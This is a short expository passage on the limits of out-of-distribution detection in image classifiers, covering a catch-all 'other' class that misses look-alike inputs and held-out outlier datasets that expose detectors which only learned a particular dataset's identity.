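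Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. An operator who knows roughly which foreign inputs to expect can choose suitable examples, but a self-driving car may meet something different every time.

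Testing on new images from the same outlier collection doesn't reveal this weakness because, as *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out, a detector can pass such a test perfectly by learning to recognise that particular dataset. When the study instead held out an entire outlier dataset, as in the three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues, more elaborate ways of combining scores no longer brought the gains seen in the usual test.
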